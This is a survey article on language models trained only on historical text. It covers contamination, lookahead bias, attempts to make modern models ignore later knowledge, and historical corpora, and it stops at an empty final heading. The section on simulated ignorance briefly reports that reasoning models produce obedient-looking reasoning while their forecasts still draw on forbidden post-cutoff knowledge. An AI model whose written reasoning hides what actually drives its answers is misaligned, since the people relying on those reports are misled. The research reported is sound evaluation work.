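# Language models trained only on old text as tests of generalization and forecasting

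## What a model with an old knowledge cutoff is, and why one would train it

A vintage language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text dated before a chosen cutoff, such as the end of 1930. Some people build these models to study the past, or simply to talk to them. Many AI researchers want them for testing, because present-day systems are trained on so much of what people have written that when one answers a hard question correctly, it is difficult to tell whether it worked the answer out or had already seen it. If a model's training text really does stop in 1930, that text cannot contain an answer first published in 1936.

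### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly short list of 32,000 tokens for a model of English from before the First World War. At each point in the text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model) so that the token that actually follows would have had a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for billions of tokens. Developers don't enter facts or grammar separately. The model learns them because they help with prediction. To put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", for example,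 the parameters have to encode that fact in some form.

Training of this kind produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which uses example conversations and graded answers to train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. Post-training can also introduce later knowledge into a vintage model. Developers usually get their example answers from living people or modern AI systems, and Luo and colleagues point out that either source would bring back the modern information that the cutoff was meant to keep out.

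A knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered a model's training data. Every language model has one, if only because training has to end. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The words "supposed to" are needed because, as Luo and colleagues note, even a modern model's behaviour can reveal a different cutoff from the one its developer reports.

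### Contamination and lookahead bias

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case in which researchers gave a base model from the Chinese company Baidu one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. After answering it, the model wrote out the next four exercises and their official solutions word for word, including the misspelling "examble", though none of this was in its input. The model scored 100 per cent on HumanEval, but only 3.66 per cent once the researchers gave no credit for exercises it could recite. The second score is a lower bound, because the model might have solved some of the recited exercises unaided, and the test can no longer show which.

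Developers try to remove test questions from their training text, mostly by searching for matching strings of words, but this misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined training data for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and found an equivalent of every problem in MBPP, another programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the reworded duplicates they had found.

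Tests of forecasting have a corresponding problem called lookahead bias, an error that arises when the model's training data already includes the outcome. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a model the transcript of Zoom's September 2019 call with investors and asked for the company's risks over the following year. The answer mentioned the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that did not exist at the time of the call. An analyst who missed this error would have overestimated the model's ability to forecast.

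Sarkar and Vafa also give an exact definition. They split an outcome into the part that one could have predicted from the information available at the time and a remainder, ε, that nobody could have. A forecasting procedure has lookahead bias when

Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0,

that is, when its forecasts vary together with the unpredictable part. Only information from later can produce such a correlation. Writing fresh questions does not help, because what has leaked is the fact and not the wording. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, accordingly class this as "temporal" contamination, a type that survives any search for copied text.

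*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that this bias cannot be measured and subtracted from the model's answers alone. The researcher wants the forecast of a model trained only on what was available at time *t*, but has the forecast of a model trained on later information as well. Once a model has seen the outcome, any correct forecast is equally consistent with skill and recall. The direct remedy is to train a model only on what was available at time *t*.

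### Evans's proposal

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a short talk whose examples run up to 2024, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans proposes training "vintage" models. Evans defines these as large language models trained on text, and possibly on images and other media, up to a particular date. The date could be 2019, which Evans calls the easier case, or 1900, or even AD 200. No Roman left an anatomically accurate picture of a bee or of an egg cracking, but Evans would let a Roman model train on modern ones, because Romans could see bees and eggs for themselves. The training data must exclude anything that people at the time could not have known.

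The name has stuck, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) credit it to Evans in *Introducing talkie*, though other groups write "history LM" or "historical LLM". Some researchers train a point-in-time series, a set of models built the same way with successive cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026), for example, presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, which is Evans's easier case.

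Three other things are easily confused with a vintage model. One is an old checkpoint, a saved copy of a model finished years ago. The training data of the early versions of GPT-4 stops in September 2021, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite economists who have used that cutoff to run clean tests on later events. An old checkpoint works as well as a vintage model for such events, but researchers can't choose its date. Large language models have existed for only a few years, so there is no checkpoint from 1989 or 1900.

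A modern model playing a historical role does not have an old cutoff, because its parameters still carry what it learned from later text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models asked to answer as period writers beat vintage models when both wrote freely, so a convincing period voice is no evidence of an old cutoff. Extra training on old books does not create one either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) says MonadGPT has no old cutoff because it is a modern model that was fine-tuned on such books.

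The last lookalike, Evans's own idea, is a "compartmentalized" model that would train on all text up to the present, with a date label on every document. Users would prompt it for a given year. It would be cheaper than a series of separate models and could draw on far more text. Evans does not consider it a true vintage model, because later documents shape the same parameters that produce its "1900" answers, and the labels may not keep the periods separate.

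### What Evans wanted to use them for

The most immediate use is the backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past questions whose outcomes the tester already knows, as investors routinely do with trading rules. Evans would take a model with a 2019 cutoff, add techniques meant to make it a good forecaster (document search, step-by-step reasoning, further training), and have it forecast the years to 2024. This tests the additions as much as the model. Evans is less interested in whether the model would have predicted a pandemic than in whether, as the first reports of one came in, it could have forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong at the time.

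A harder test is whether the model can invent things. Evans suggests testing whether a model trained up to 1989 can come up with ideas that have since proved good, such as the web, quantum computing, blockchains, behavioural economics and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a cutoff of 1600, the list would include Newton's laws, probability theory and evolution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could come up with general relativity. Evans also sees a use for these models in training. A system meant to produce true forecasts or sound science needs examples of success to learn from, and history supplies many whose outcomes are already known.

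Evans also suggests uses for historians. One could train a model on both Chinese and Western texts, a combination no scholar had in the year 1200, and see what it produces. One could also measure how original an idea was when it appeared, for example by giving a model with a 1904 cutoff the original paper on special relativity and measuring how far the text departs from the model's predictions.

The usual measure for this is bits per byte. As a text goes by, the model gives each token a probability *p*, and the token costs −log₂ *p* bits. A token at even odds costs one bit, a token at one in eight costs three, and a token that the model was nearly certain of costs almost nothing. The measure adds up these costs and divides by the length of the text:

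bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

In plain English text a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. Luo and colleagues write the formula with natural logarithms and divide by ln 2, which gives the same number.

A model with a 1930 cutoff might use 120 bits to encode a 100-byte sentence about an event of 1925, and 160 bits to encode a sentence of the same length about an event of 1955. That is 1.2 bits per byte for the first and 1.6 for the second. Over the whole sentence, the difference adds up to 40 bits, which means the model gave the second sentence a probability 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times lower. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens lets researchers compare models that split text differently.

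The measure depends on wording as well as content. A sentence can be hard for the model to predict because its idea is new, because it contains a rare surname, or because the writer had an odd style. Researchers therefore run the same sentences through a second model as a control, a practice that *Lüshi-1840* traces to work by Lazaridou and colleagues. If a modern model also has trouble predicting the 1955 sentence, the wording is probably the reason.

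### Too little text, leaks and cost

Evans estimates that a leading model trains on perhaps 50 trillion words. Less text than that survives from the past, or at least less has been digitised. Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and estimate that they could collect well over a trillion, still only a few per cent of Evans's figure. Evans is not very worried about the shortfall for recent dates, because the text missing for 1990 is mostly online chatter. The scientific papers, encyclopedias and economic statistics survive, and those matter more for forecasting and invention. For earlier dates, scanning more documents cannot fill every gap, because engineers and craftsmen in 1800 knew a great deal that they never wrote down.

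A second language model can expand a small collection of text by paraphrasing and rearranging the real documents to make synthetic data. If the second model is modern, it may add modern facts. To avoid this, Evans suggests bootstrapping, which means training a weak 1900 model on clean text and using it to write extra training text for a stronger one.

The next obstacle is temporal leakage, the entry of information from after the cutoff into a model, its training signals or its test questions. Evans does not expect anyone to eliminate it, because what archives keep depends on what later generations came to care about, an effect Evans calls "a shadow of the future on past data". Sarkar and Vafa describe the same effect in finance. If every article in a collection predates the cutoff, but someone assembled the collection later and included only firms that were still in business, a model trained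 on it will tend to be optimistic about the firms that survived. Evans hopes leakage can be kept low enough for the tests to remain interesting, so researchers have to measure how much there is.

Evans puts the cost of training a leading model at upwards of $200 million, and training a separate model for each date multiplies that cost. Forking would save some of the money. A developer trains one model on everything up to 2021 and then copies it; one copy makes further passes over the old text while the other continues to 2022 and beyond. Small models cost far less. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, the programmer Cristi Constantin (2026) reports spending about $80 on a pre-1900 model with 340 million parameters. A vintage model can therefore be cheap, but one capable enough for its failures to be informative is expensive.

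### The argument, step by step

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". Spelled out, the reasoning behind tests on such models goes like this:

1. The model has not seen the later fact, whether that fact is an event, a discovery or a way of doing something.
2. A correct answer about it was therefore not recalled.
3. So the model inferred the answer from older material.

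The first premise is a claim about data, and the leakage described above is a reason not to assume it is true. The sections on the dated text collections and on how later knowledge leaks in both examine this premise.

The second premise fails if the old text already contained the answer, perhaps under another name. This can easily happen, as Evans's list for the 1989 model shows. The physicist David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, one of the foundations of behavioural economics, in 1979. A 1989 model could recall both. Earlier physicists had also published many of the ingredients of relativity and quantum theory, so the second premise is most doubtful in the sections on rediscovering those theories and on whether language models can form new ones.

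A model can be right in ways that the third premise leaves out. If yes and no answers are equally common, guessing will be right about half the time. A tester who knows the answer can accidentally reveal it in the prompt. Angulo and colleagues also describe distributional contamination, where a new question follows a template that appears many times in the training data. They note that this can happen even when the tester writes every question after the cutoff. An old cutoff therefore rules out recall of the particular fact, but doesn't establish how much reasoning went into the answer. The sections on forecasting, and on skills and norms that came after the cutoff, examine this premise, and the section on what success or failure can show covers the whole argument.

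All of this effort to secure the first premise would be unnecessary if researchers could make an existing modern model, which is far more capable, answer as though it had never learned the later facts.

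## Whether a modern model can set aside what it knows

Simulated ignorance means asking or training a modern model to act as if it did not know what happened after a given date. In the simplest version, a researcher gives the best available model a one-sentence instruction at the top of the prompt. If that is not enough, they can fine-tune the model on old writing, try to delete the later knowledge, or use date labels to steer it to a given year.

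### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction such as "use only information available before May 2009" does not change the model's parameters. Researchers who use one hope that the model has learned when each fact became known and can leave out those that became known after the cutoff.

The Zoom example in the previous section came from a larger experiment. Sarkar and Vafa took 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, gave the opening of each to Meta's Llama 2 70B, and asked for the company's risks in 2020. COVID-19 appeared in 12.2 per cent of the answers when the prompt included no instruction about dates, and in 6.8 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to consider only information up to the call.

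The researchers also tested the model on 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave it both candidates' biographies, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked who would win. In races with margins of 0.5 to 2 per cent, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Political scientists treat results that close as practically random, so the model was almost certainly relying on election results in its training data.

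Some researchers instead mask the text, removing names and dates so that the model cannot connect it with what happened next. Sarkar and Vafa found that GPT-4 could still name the company in 70 per cent of masked earnings calls, and in 61 per cent when they removed product names too. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) reports the same weakness in predicting whether companies would later have to correct their accounts. A model given only the company's name scored nearly as well as one given the whole transcript.

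Newer models follow the instruction better, though not reliably. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models about events while imposing a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days earlier. On average, GPT-5.4 revealed the outcome on 22 per cent of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 42 per cent. The first two leaked mainly when the cutoff was close to the event, about half the time at one day before it and 5 to 7 per cent of the time at 30 days. The wording and order of the prompt also affected leakage, which they should not do if a model applies the cutoff reliably. Models leaked less when the prompt explicitly restricted their knowledge than when it told them to assume that today was the cutoff date, and less when the restriction came before the question than after it.

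### When the later fact is not what the question asks about

The results so far mostly concern facts that the model can recognise as later than the cutoff. It is harder for a model to ignore a later event that affects the answer but that the question doesn't mention. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases using separate sets of questions. One set asks directly about things that changed, such as who the US president is. Another asks for the meaning of words like "TikTok", which before the app could only suggest the sound of a clock. The third asks, for example, in which year Tokyo would host the Olympics, given a cutoff of 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021.

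Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked on about 82.5 per cent of the direct questions and 70 per cent of the word meanings, but on only 19.2 per cent of the indirect questions. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 reached about 70 per cent and OpenAI's o3 about 50.

Better prompts also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. This raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the indirect questions from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. (Their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff.) The standard request to "think step by step" cut GPT-4o's rate to 25.1 per cent. Asai and colleagues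 suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up the facts the model is supposed to ignore.

The Olympics question is easier than a real forecasting question, though, because the Games are scheduled every four years. A model that knows about the delay can still work out what someone in 2018 would have said. On a real forecasting question, the model has to give the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome, and there is no rule for finding that number.

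Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this case on nine models. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 276 after the latest. They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. They then told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups of questions. In fact it closed only 48 per cent of the gap between them. For business questions it closed 91 per cent, and for politics and geopolitics only 33 per cent, perhaps because the training data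 contains so much more about elections and wars.

Human forecasters scored about the same on the two groups of questions, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was if anything slightly better.

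When the models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction, more than 98 per cent of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the gap remained, so a tester cannot rely on the reasoning to reveal the leak. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100 per cent and cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that took place after its supposed cutoff. The three reasoning models referred to later events least often but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks obedient, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

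Even a modest leak can ruin a measurement of forecasting ability. Suppose a model with no foresight remembers the outcomes of one question in five and answers those with certainty, but answers 50 per cent to the rest. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is better than the human forecasters' score.

### Knowing where the boundary is

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models misunderstand what they are not allowed to know. It used fiction, where the experimenter controls every fact. A model plays a character who doesn't speak Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

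Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counts how often the model mentions the secret from the scene it was given, then subtracts how often it mentions the twin's secret, to remove lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download), the characters used speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often, even though most of the models correctly answered a separate question about what the character could perceive.

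Five of the six commercial models rarely leaked, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of zero, so models can learn to set aside what they know. But the skill is fragile in some models. When Zhang changed the prompt's layout and the character's description, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rose from 0 to 21 points. Giving the open-weight models only what the character could observe worked for all 11, reducing the leak from 61 points to zero.

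Zhang's task is easier than simulating 1930 in two ways. First, the secret is a single fact in the prompt, where the model can identify it as off limits, whereas knowledge of the years since 1930 is spread through the parameters. Second, the task can be repeated with a different secret to see whether the model's answer changes, but nobody can rerun the model on a world where an election went the other way to see whether its forecast changes.

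### Fine-tuning on old text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples and, unlike prompting, changes its parameters. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with training from scratch, using books published between 1905 and 1914.

In the first test, models continued passages from these books, and a second model, trained to guess when a text was written, dated the continuations. The score measures how far the distribution of guessed dates differed from that for real passages, with zero meaning no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after seeing twenty, with most of its continuations dated to the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned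 on about 2,000 passages, scored 0.002, so fine-tuning worked as well as training from scratch when judged by apparent date alone.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects we now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which doctors often blamed on a fungus then and attribute to a vitamin deficiency now. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on most of these passages, for $29.50, and had it answer questions about the rest. Expert readers then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from the period. They chose the period text 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, and the answers from two models without fine-tuning 10 and 4 per cent. The test did not include GPT-1914, whose prose is much less coherent than GPT-4o's.

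None of this removes later knowledge. Training on a few hundred passages can teach a model to write about a fungus, but it does not erase what the model learned about vitamins.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model to respect a given cutoff date. They had a stronger model write critiques of sample answers, pointing out which facts were too late, and trained the smaller model to produce such critiques. The share of questions on which the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave away the outcome fell from 76.75 to 0.75 per cent. In longer, encyclopedia-style answers, the share of claims that came from after the cutoff fell less, from 21.8 to 14.0 per cent.

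The first of those results is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because the measure counts a leak whenever the model's answer matches what really happened. A correct forecast made without using the remembered outcome therefore counts as a leak, while a refusal or a wrong answer does not. A model that has learned to avoid the outcome it remembers also has lookahead bias by Sarkar and Vafa's definition, because its forecasts still vary with the unpredictable part of that outcome, but in the opposite direction.

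### Deleting the knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen facts from a finished model, usually by training it to stop producing them while leaving everything else intact. Developers mostly want it for removing private or dangerous information.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often infer it from related facts. For instance, a model made to forget who won the Second World War could work it out from the Nuremberg trials or the division of Berlin. The paper proposes mapping the chains of facts that lead back to the deleted one and cutting them with as little damage as possible. This makes the model forget individual facts more thoroughly.

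A cutoff of 1930 would require much more unlearning. The developer would have to remove every later event and the accompanying changes in vocabulary, science and manners, while keeping the general skill that makes a modern model useful. The model learned much of that skill from the same later text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens doubted that unlearning would be any easier than training from scratch, since it would have to erase a whole social context. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether unlearning could work better than prompts on forecasting questions.

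### Date labels

Evans's "compartmentalized" model depends on date labels in its training data. Ordinary models did not train with such labels, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related question, whether a date in the prompt changes which year a model treats as current.

There are two ways to measure which year a model treats as the present. One is to ask it for the current year. The other is to compare the verb tenses it predicts for different years. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which present and future forms are together more likely than past forms. In 13 base models, it fell within 0.85 years of the real knowledge cutoff on average.

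The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply can change separately. Researchers fine-tuned a small open model with a stated date in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different dates between 1900 and 2250. It repeated the date correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its implied year matched that date only 1.7 per cent of the time. When given the year 1988, for example, it stated 1988 but used verb tenses that implied 2022. Among larger models, the best result for the implied year was 53.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on text with every year shifted worked only for target years near the model's real present. Direct edits to the parameters could change either year but left the other almost unchanged.

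The experiment tested verb tense rather than knowledge of events, so it doesn't measure leakage. It suggests that a date added late mainly affects what the model says about the date. Evans's labels would be there from the start, while the model is still learning which verbs go with which years, so they might work better, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they would.

### The case for using a modern model

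Underwood and colleagues returned to the problem in September 2026 with *Chronologic*, a benchmark that provides the strongest evidence in favour of modern models. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. For each question, the model receives a description of the writer to imitate, such as an Indian historian of the 1920s, and must fill a gap in a passage, write a new passage, or answer a question of knowledge or inference. Another model compares the response with the period source.

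| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

Scores are out of 100, and real period answers average about 90 on the hardest questions. Talkie-1930, the 13-billion-parameter model that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931, scores far below the recent reasoning models in all three columns. Its answers also sound less like the right decade than GPT-6 Astra's. A judge model dated Talkie's answers almost 13 years too late on average, and Astra's 4 years too late. In 2025 Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past might require training on period text. They and their co-authors now think the first convincing historical chatbots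 may come from models that reflect on their own anachronisms rather than from models with no knowledge of the present.

Talkie does lead the open-weight models in every category on another measure, which compares the probability a model gives to the real period answer with the probability it gives to wrong or anachronistic ones. On filling gaps, its base model ranked a real answer highest 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for its modern twin, which has the same design but was trained on web text. This measure is useful to a historian who wants to know how likely a sentence was in 1910. Producing one good sentence on request is a different task, which a capable modern model can do after reasoning at length.

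Talkie did poorly partly because it is a much weaker model, but also because *Chronologic* does not reward ignorance of later events. The right answer to each question is in an old text, so knowing what came later does no harm if the model keeps it out of the answer. It may even help, since a writer who knows that doctors now blame a vitamin deficiency for beri-beri knows what to leave out of an article set in 1910. In a test of forecasting or discovery, the right answer is the later fact itself. If a researcher gave a modern model the medical evidence available in 1910 and asked which explanation of beri-beri deserved more study, it may recommend diet in convincing period prose, but nobody could tell whether it had weighed the evidence or remembered the result.

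### Where simulated ignorance is good enough

Simulated ignorance is good enough when people will judge the text itself. If a student wants to interview a simulated Victorian engineer, or a novelist wants to check whether a speech sounds right for 1890, a recent commercial model will usually work better than a vintage one. It can still lapse into pastiche. Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models overdo the period style, putting "thee" and "thou" in the wrong places and making women too pious. A researcher can also use a modern model with a pretend cutoff to debug a forecasting system, provided nobody reports the resulting score as a measure of foresight.

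Asking a modern model to set aside what it knows is not good enough when a conclusion depends on the model not having known something. That rules out using one to measure forecasting skill on past events or to run rediscovery tests. The problem can also affect research on people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a source from 1930 would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. They rejected a modern model with a period persona, because later knowledge might leak into its answers, and had some of their 240 participants talk to Talkie instead. The belief weakened more in this group than in participants who talked to GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the difference to the cutoff alone, since Talkie is also smaller and less fluent.

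A failure under simulated ignorance is also hard to interpret. A model that does badly even with a chance to remember the answer may be a poor forecaster, but the instruction to hold back may also have made it discard information it was permitted to use. Zhang found that when models filtered their own information before answering, they dropped permitted facts along with forbidden ones. A researcher who needs a later fact to be absent has to keep it out of the training text.

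## The dated text collections and the models trained on them

Developers need a lot of text to train a model and a reliable date for each piece to keep later facts out. They can get both from the web if the cutoff is in the past decade or so, but for much earlier cutoffs they depend on what libraries bought, kept and scanned. A vintage model's training data therefore has the same gaps as those libraries' collections, and some of the errors in their catalogues.

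### The collections

The most important historical collection so far is Institutional Books, the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library. The library began scanning its books with Google in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) count 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. About 60 per cent of the library's records for the scanned collection have a date between 1820 and 1920, with a peak between 1880 and 1910. Almost a third have no usable date.

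Levine and colleagues used the collection for Talkie, and it makes up 97.7 per cent of the training text for TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues' 1913 model. Much of the collection is unusable for these models. About half is not in English, according to *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues also dropped later books and badly transcribed ones, and finished with 52.7 billion tokens.

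The other historical collections are smaller or more specialised. The British Library's digitised books date from about 1510 to 1900, most of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, runs from 1802 to the present. The Royal Society Corpus contains scientific writing from 1665 to 1996. After cutting these collections off at 1913 and cleaning them, Luo and colleagues kept 915 million tokens from the British Library, 193 million from Hansard and 70 million from the Royal Society, together about 2 per cent of their corpus. They also included 39 million tokens of trial proceedings, which are closer to ordinary speech, from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

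American Stories contains articles from nearly 20 million scanned pages of American newspapers. Newspapers are harder to transcribe than books because software has to work out where each column and article begins. The makers of American Stories built their own tools for this. Boston Public Library and the Harvard group behind Institutional Books have since released another open dataset drawn from 135 years of newspapers.

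Talkie's training text is the most varied, with newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. Levine and colleagues credit the Internet Archive and the Common Pile, a large collection of free text, for making such work possible. The collection has more than 130,000 English-language books from the Library of Congress alone, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

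### Whose writing it is

These collections all over-represent people who got into print, and the works that large libraries chose to keep. Luo and colleagues describe their corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, with nothing specifically from other English-speaking regions. Hansard adds politicians and the Royal Society adds scientists. The Old Bailey records are an exception because they include the words of witnesses and the accused, but they make up less than a thousandth of the corpus.

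Asking a model about itself reveals the effect. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and home, as he describes in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. The personas in the answers were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Typical professions were physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a typesetter). Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in Talkie, according to Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), whose headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

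The collections also over-represent some decades. Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One copy named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the president. Most of TypewriterLM's text likewise comes from between 1800 and 1900, although its cutoff is 1913. A researcher studying what someone could have predicted in 1930 would want a model trained heavily on newspapers from that year, but a 1930 cutoff guarantees only that the training text includes nothing later.

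### Models with historical cutoffs

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | a series, 1900 to 1963 | 110 million | American Stories newspapers |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 on |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | British texts from 1837 on |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
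| Ranke-4B | a series, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Unlike the others, StoriesLM is a BERT model. It fills gaps in a text and turns passages into numbers for statistical work, so nobody can hold a conversation with it. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, and the developer of GPT-1900 later gave it extra training for tests on physics. All the models except Ranke-4B are entirely or almost entirely in English. Lüshi-1840, which is outside this group, uses text in classical Chinese.

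Luo and colleagues chose a cutoff of 1913 because it is the last year before the First World War, while Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on everything up to then. Levine and colleagues released Talkie in April 2026 under an open licence but without its training text (Willison, 2026), which makes a surprising answer harder to check. By contrast, if TypewriterLM's output seems to include information from after its cutoff, anyone can search its published corpus for the source.

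When Levine and colleagues released Talkie, they were training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect a trillion or more tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By early December there was no sign of the larger model. Their account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists the base model, a conversational version and the modern twin.

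Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a twelve-month project at the University of Oxford, begun in September 2026, to train an open model on the university's digitised collections. The project has not yet released a model. Its texts should be cleaner than most, because scholars have already edited and checked them. But the project aims to help with humanities research, and its plan does not commit it to a cutoff date.

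### Point-in-time series with recent cutoffs

To test a trading rule on news from 2016, financial economists need a model trained only on text from before 2016, and they need another model with a cutoff one year later for news from 2017. Four groups have built series of models with yearly cutoffs.

| Series | Yearly cutoffs | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | 2011 to 2022 | about 0.1 billion | news and Wikipedia |
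| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | 1999 to 2024 | up to 1.5 billion | text available by each cutoff |
| DatedGPT | 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | 2013 to 2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens by the last cutoff |

ChronoBERT, like StoriesLM, processes text but cannot generate it. ChronoGPT can, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adds versions that follow instructions. The paper presents the accuracy of these models' forecasts as a conservative lower bound on how well one could have predicted the outcome at the time.

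In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built PIT-4B by training a single model on web text in chronological order and saving a copy at the end of each year's text. This takes much less computation per cutoff than starting again every time, but each later copy has been trained on more text as well as later text. If the 2020 copy beats the 2014 copy at some task, the extra training may be the only reason. *DatedGPT* avoids this problem by training all twelve models from scratch on equal amounts of text, using about 2,000 hours of processor time for each. After post-training, their average scores on general tests range from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent, so the choice of year makes little difference to general ability.

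### Dating the documents

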